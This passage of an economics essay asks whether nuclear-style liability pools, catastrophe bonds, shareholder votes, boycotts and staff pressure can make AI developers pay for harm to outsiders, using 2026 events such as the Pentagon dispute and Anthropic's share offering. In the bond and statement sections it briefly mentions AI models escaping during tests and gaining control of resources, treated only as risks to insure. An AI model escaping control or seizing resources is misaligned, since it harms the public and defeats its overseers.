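The best-known precedent for insuring a technology that could cause a catastrophe is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would not take on the full risk of commercial nuclear power, and utilities would not build reactors without protection from lawsuits. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies on the nuclear model. In its current form, the American scheme works as follows:

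1. The owner of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for the site.
2. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With roughly 95 reactors, this pool comes to almost $16 billion.
3. The law caps the industry's total liability at the sum of the insurance and the pool, a little over $16 billion.
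4. If the damage is greater still, the law says that Congress will take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. No fund exists for this purpose.

| Damage from one accident | Private insurance pays | All reactor owners pay | Left for taxpayers or victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | Nothing |
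| $100 billion | $500 million | About $16 billion | About $84 billion |

Congress could recover some of the last sum from the industry, but it has not committed to doing so. Losses of that size are possible, since compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has reached several times the American cap.

The pool charges careful owners as much as careless ones. In the $5 billion accident, each reactor's share would be about $47 million, whether its owner had caused the accident or had a perfect record. As in Friedman's plan for AI developers, owners have a reason to watch one another because they pay for one another's accidents. But Trout points out that they did not set up an effective system for doing so when Congress created the pool in 1975. They did so only after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a plant that already had liability insurance.

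After that accident, the owners realised that another one could turn the public against all of them. They founded an institute to inspect plants and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers the American nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but says it works partly because a federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence.

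The mutual, however, mainly insures owners against damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns. It protects neighbours indirectly, because an accident that releases radiation usually wrecks the reactor too. AI developers have no similar reason to protect outsiders, because a model that helps an attacker shut down a hospital does not damage the developer's data centre. An AI mutual would therefore have a financial reason to prevent such attacks only if the law made its members pay for them.

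CSIS raises the further difficulty that AI models are more widely spread than nuclear reactors. American reactors are few, stay in known places and answer to one federal agency. There are also few leading AI developers, but their models run inside thousands of other businesses, and a thief could copy a stolen model to any country. A $16 billion cap like the nuclear one would also cover only about 0.3% of the losses in a $5 trillion worst case.

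### Selling the risk to investors

Financial markets have far more money than insurers do, and catastrophe bonds let insurers draw on it. Investors who buy a hurricane bond earn a high return in most years but lose some or all of their money if a severe enough storm strikes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the proceeds in safe assets. The developer would pay investors every year, and if a specified disaster happened, the proceeds would go towards the damage. The most likely buyers are hedge funds and the specialised funds that already buy hurricane bonds.

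AI Frontiers calculates the developer's yearly payment, as a share of the money raised, as

payment = e + m × e

If investors expect to lose an average of 2% a year and demand an extra return of four to six times that for taking the risk, the developer pays 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together support roughly $350 million to $500 million in bonds. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

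Each developer's payment would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices. A developer that halved its risk would halve its payment under the formula, saving $5 million a year. That is a weak incentive for a company like Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in one quarter. Even in a market ten times larger, the saving would be about $50 million.

Investors may also like AI bonds less than hurricane bonds. A hurricane rarely moves the stock market, but an AI disaster large enough to trigger a payment would probably also send technology shares down, so investors would lose on both at once. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares, at some cost. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the danger is probably greater than developers assume. It might equally mean that investors don't know how large the danger is.

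### When would a bond pay?

Everything depends on the trigger, the event that releases the money. AI Frontiers compares three kinds:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount | Fast | The event may be a poor sign of real harm |
| Total AI losses across the industry pass a set level | Nobody has to prove whose model was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of others' accidents |

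A bond could, for example, set money aside when a measurable failure occurs and pay it out once a court confirms who is liable.

Under a related proposal, for "AI risk bonds", each developer would choose its own trigger, and victims would receive money directly from the fund. Its supporters expect investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is vague or badly designed, with auditors to help them judge. That may well discourage vagueness, but investors have no reason to object to a trigger that is clear and almost never met. If they lose everything when the bond pays out and care only about average returns, they need

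R = r / (1 − q)

where r is what a safe investment returns, R is what the bond returns if nothing goes wrong, and q is the chance that it pays out. If safe investments earn 4% and q is 2%, the bond has to earn about 6.1%. If the developer narrows the trigger so that q falls to 0.5%, the bond has to earn only 4.5%. The developer saves money and the investors take less risk, while the outsiders who lose their compensation have no part in the deal. A regulator would have to set a minimum standard for triggers on their behalf.

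### Disasters that no market would survive

Bonds and insurance policies are promises to pay, so they have value only if banks, courts and governments still function. An AI catastrophe bond's reserves might be held in US government debt, which would be of little use to victims if the disaster had brought down the government. After human extinction, nobody would be left to receive a payout, so catastrophe bonds, like ordinary bonds, could not make a reckless developer pay for that risk. At most, the price of an AI catastrophe bond reflects disasters large enough to trigger it but small enough for financial markets to keep functioning.

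AI Frontiers and Trout argue that covering these smaller catastrophes would also make the largest ones less likely. This is plausible where the two have the same cause. For example, an insurer that made developers stop their models from escaping during tests would reduce the risk of any harm an escaped model might do, large or small. But a developer can also cut its insured losses by keeping its models out of power stations and hospitals while it builds more dangerous systems in-house. Its premiums might then fall even though the risk of extinction had increased.

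Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters that no private insurer could cover. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, because nobody would receive a payout, and the government could spend the money on safety. Setting the rate would be hard because officials would have no past disasters from which to estimate whether the yearly risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the premium would have to be ten times as high if it was 1 in 1,000.

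## Can customers, staff and investors who care about outsiders fill the gap?

A company that harms strangers may lose customers, staff and investors who object to the harm. Some drivers avoided Volkswagen because of the pollution, and some researchers refuse to work for AI developers they consider reckless. Counterparties might act from conscience, or from self-interest, because one company's accident could damage other companies they own or run. If enough of them act for outsiders, the returned share will be higher than their own losses suggest, which is the main remaining objection to the argument that markets protect only those who deal with a firm.

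### Leaving, or staying to argue

People who dislike what a company does can leave it, by selling its shares or boycotting its products, or stay and press it to change, by voting at shareholder meetings or lobbying managers. Economists call these options exit and voice. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares them in a model where each company can pay a cost d to avoid doing harm h to the public. The harm spreads so thinly across the world that no investor or customer notices her own part of it. But some people care about others, and value a dollar of somebody else's welfare at λ dollars of their own, with λ between 0 and 1.

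A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company votes to avoid the harm if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

The left-hand side is the net gain to everyone else, multiplied by how much she cares about them, and the right-hand side is her share of the cost.

Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic waste product into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million, and releasing it did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company and would have borne $3.8 million of the cost of burning the waste. By the formula, the family would have preferred to pollute if it valued a dollar to other people at less than about 1 cent to itself. This calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. If DuPont had burned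 the waste, an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents and everyone else would have gained $331 million, so she would have voted to burn it if she cared about other people at all.

If most shareholders are small, diversified and even slightly public-spirited, a vote gives the best result for society. It also stops shareholders from leaving the sacrifice to others, because they all pay once the majority has decided.

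Exit is weaker because other people can undo it. When conscientious investors sell a polluter's shares, the price dips and less scrupulous investors buy them. In the model, if a fifth of investors refuse to hold polluters, share values fall by only a fifth of the cost of cleaning up, and fewer than a fifth of companies clean up. Each investor who sells also gives up profit for a small effect, so only those who care a lot will do it. With DuPont's figures, nobody would sell unless some investors valued a dollar for someone else at 4 cents or more of their own money. Consumer boycotts work in the same way, and boycotters are also tempted to go back to the cheaper product once companies have changed.

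The evidence that Broccardo and colleagues cite mostly fits the model. Investors who divested from South Africa under apartheid had no measurable effect on South African companies' share prices. Boycotts have a mixed record, with 24 of 90 judged at least partly successful in one study. They seem to work mainly through bad publicity, which the model leaves out. Shareholders have become more willing to use their votes. The share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021.

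When the model is applied to AI, its most doubtful assumption is that everybody knows h. DuPont's shareholders could have compared $19 million with $350 million if they had seen the figures. Two shareholders of an AI developer who care equally about strangers may still vote in opposite ways, because one thinks a safety measure would prevent a catastrophe and the other thinks it would achieve nothing. Voting also does nothing for outsiders if most shareholders are entirely selfish. Exit then works somewhat better, because a minority can act without winning a vote.

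### The users who left ChatGPT

A large test of customer exit came in February 2026. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Most of the people who objected were worried about those the military might watch or kill, and had no reason to fear worse treatment as ChatGPT customers.

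Users reacted immediately to the Pentagon deal. The number of Americans removing the ChatGPT app from their phones nearly quadrupled on 28 February, according to Sensor Tower figures in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of the app rose by 775% that day. Downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and by 51% the next day, when ChatGPT's fell by 13%, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States.

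The lasting effect is much harder to find. By June, ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, counted 700,000 people who had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That is 0.07% of a billion. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, a large sum compared with a $200 million contract. But many probably used the free version, and by then the campaign was also objecting to political donations by OpenAI's president.

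ChatGPT's market share did fall below 50% for the first time that June, but Hale (*ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026) attributes this to users choosing Google's Gemini, and Google also had a Pentagon contract for AI. Users often change chatbots for ordinary reasons. A study of American card payments found that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their paying subscribers for a year (Lisa, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, 2026). Nordqvist (*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, 2026) describes the same study and links much of the movement to new releases. Customers who can switch this easily can also leave on principle, but a company that loses more than half its subscribers every year may barely notice them.

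The boycotters also may not have targeted the more dangerous company. Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits in OpenAI's contract similar to those Anthropic had asked for. Few users could have read the two sets of terms and judged which would better protect strangers.

A customer who wants the opposite can also outweigh concern for outsiders. The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, responded to the refusal by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that the company warned investors in the prospectus that other customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection because of the dispute.

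### Scarce researchers

Staff may have more power than customers. A developer can replace a lost subscriber through advertising, but few people know how to train the most advanced models. Broccardo and colleagues expect worker boycotts to succeed more often than consumer boycotts where skilled workers are hard to replace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this already happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and grants that commercial competition also pushes the other way. The account is plausible, but it comes from an interested party and includes no figures.

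Google's staff pushed the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but its withdrawal did little for the people the drones filmed. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon hired other companies, including Palantir, to continue the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

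Resignations can also weaken pressure from inside a company, because the people who leave tend to be those who cared most. In May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems left the company, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic, where his work may have offset the loss to outsiders from his leaving OpenAI.

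Staff who remain sometimes speak up together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They did not ask their own employers to slow down first, explaining that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone.

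### Owners of the whole market

Some investors have a selfish reason to care about harm to others. A pension fund that owns shares in every listed company loses money if an AI developer's model shuts down the banks, airlines and shops in its portfolio. So the fund might press the developer to be careful even if that lowered the developer's profits.

Suppose an accident would cost a developer's shareholders $1 trillion, other listed companies $2 trillion and everybody else $3 trillion. A safety measure that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to people who own only the developer, $30 billion to people who own the whole stock market, and $60 billion to society. If the measure costs $20 billion, diversified owners will want it, but founders who think only of their own shares will not. If it costs $40 billion, neither group will want it, even though it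 is worth more than that to society.

Diversified owners also have less to gain from a race between developers. A fund that owns two rivals makes nothing when one takes the other's customers, so it has no reason to want either to get ahead by cutting testing short. That would reduce one of the pressures on developers to be less cautious.

But harm lowers a portfolio's value only when it reduces profits. If criminals use a chatbot to empty pensioners' savings accounts, no company bears the loss, and firms that sell fraud protection may earn more. Broccardo and colleagues set the portfolio argument aside partly because they are interested in harm to people who don't invest as well as people who do. The portfolio also includes chipmakers, data-centre builders and thousands of companies that hope to profit from AI, so its owner may want development to go faster.

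The fund's managers also have a financial reason not to press developers on safety. A fund that owns 5% of the market and spends $10 million persuading a developer to be safer bears the whole cost, while other investors get 95% of the benefit to shareholders. The fund's clients want to survive as much as anyone else, but diversification gives them no further reason to prevent extinction.

### What made nuclear operators police one another

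Companies may also restrain one another if the public blames all of them for what one does. After the Volkswagen scandal, American sales of other German cars also fell. The American nuclear industry is the best example of companies acting on the danger of shared blame before a second disaster.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it frightened the public, and the federal regulator did not approve the construction of another new reactor until 2012. Every operator suffered for an accident at one company's plant, making them what the political scientist Joseph Rees later called "hostages of each other". That is why they set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, before the end of 1979.

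The institute's teams include engineers from other plants, who know what a badly run control room looks like. They spend weeks at a site and give it a grade. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives together, so the head of a poorly run company has to face colleagues whose businesses he is endangering. Over the next two decades, emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and American reactors' output rose from less than 60% of its maximum to almost 90%. The regulator had also tightened its rules, so the institute was not responsible for all of the improvement. The higher output suggests that much of what made the plants safer also made them more profitable.

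Peer pressure was not enough without government action. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. Then, in March 1987, the federal regulator found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. The institute sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the chairman and president soon left. The owner could ignore other companies' complaints until the shutdown was losing it money every day.

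It also helped that the operators hardly competed. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by state officials, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. Most could also pass the cost of safety on to their customers.

AI developers share some of these conditions. There are only a few leading developers, and a disaster at any of them could bring strict laws for all. Suppose an accident that did $5 trillion of harm led to laws that cost each of five developers $200 billion. The industry would lose $1 trillion, equal to a fifth of the harm, and each developer would have a reason to watch the other four.

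However, AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and the safety methods they might share are often close to their commercial secrets. When users turned against OpenAI in February 2026, many downloaded Claude rather than giving up chatbots. A scandal that sends customers to a rival gives the rival no reason to prevent the next one. Also, anyone could see which reactor had failed, but investigators may never learn which model wrote an attacker's program. The Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of leading developers, shares safety research but does not inspect its members. No American regulator licenses AI developers as the nuclear regulator licenses reactors, so the AI equivalent of Peach Bottom might stay open.

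### Anthropic's share offering

Investors had an unusually clear chance to act on their conscience in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged, as Nolan reports, that people inside the company shared the concern. Amodei had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

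On 18 November, the day before trading began, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it says could escape human control, while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Oliver Hart, the Nobel laureate who co-wrote the paper on exit and voice. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

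Anthropic priced its shares at $83 the same day, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It had originally expected a price between $70 and $78. The sale raised about $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offer price, even though worries about AI had pushed the main American indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

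These figures show that the warnings did not prevent the sale or force Anthropic to sell cheaply. They also show how little exit would have achieved. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. On that figure, investors behind 85% of the orders could have withdrawn on principle and left enough buyers for every share, though perhaps at a lower price. (Investors often ask for more than they want in a popular offering, so the real margin was probably smaller.)

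The price cannot show that investors ignored the danger. It reflects everything they expect, including sales, costs, competition and the hope of reselling at a higher price. Suppose they thought the shares would be worth $92 if nothing went wrong and saw a 10% chance of an accident that would make them worthless. They would pay about $83, the same as if they expected the shares to be worth $83 and saw no danger. An event study cannot separate the two cases, because the shares had no market price before the prospectus came out. Investors had also been placing orders for days before the critics published their statement, and Amodei's fears were already well known. A fear of extinction also would not have given investors a reason to prefer another company's shares.

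### Who can outvote the founders?

If divesting puts little pressure on a company, conscientious investors might buy shares and vote instead. But according to its prospectus, Anthropic issued a single special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders, and that share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A safety proposal on such a matter would fail if the founders opposed it, even if every other shareholder supported it.

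Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not its shareholders, elects a majority of the board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a hospital that suffered an attack could not.

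Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect conscientious shareholders to reduce profits may adopt unequal voting rights to keep them out. Anthropic says it has its trust for the opposite reason, to protect the company's mission. Both effects are possible, because the structure stops shareholders from demanding either more caution or less. It also makes a hostile takeover by a buyer who cares only about profit almost impossible. Outsiders therefore depend on the judgement of seven founders and a few trustees, whom they did not choose and cannot remove.

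### Restraint chosen by managers

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

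No shareholder vote or boycott forced the delay. Anthropic may have hoped to impress recruits or lawmakers, but a company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would hardly have chosen it. The delay counts against the assumption that developers respond only to profit.

The delay may do little to reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate does not count any benefit from better security. If the extra weeks stopped a thief from copying the model, they would help outsiders far more than a three-day postponement would.

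Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more. According to the group's model, continuing the practice throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four. He would prefer a much longer slowdown that other countries had agreed to. Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, and its rivals are not obliged to copy it.
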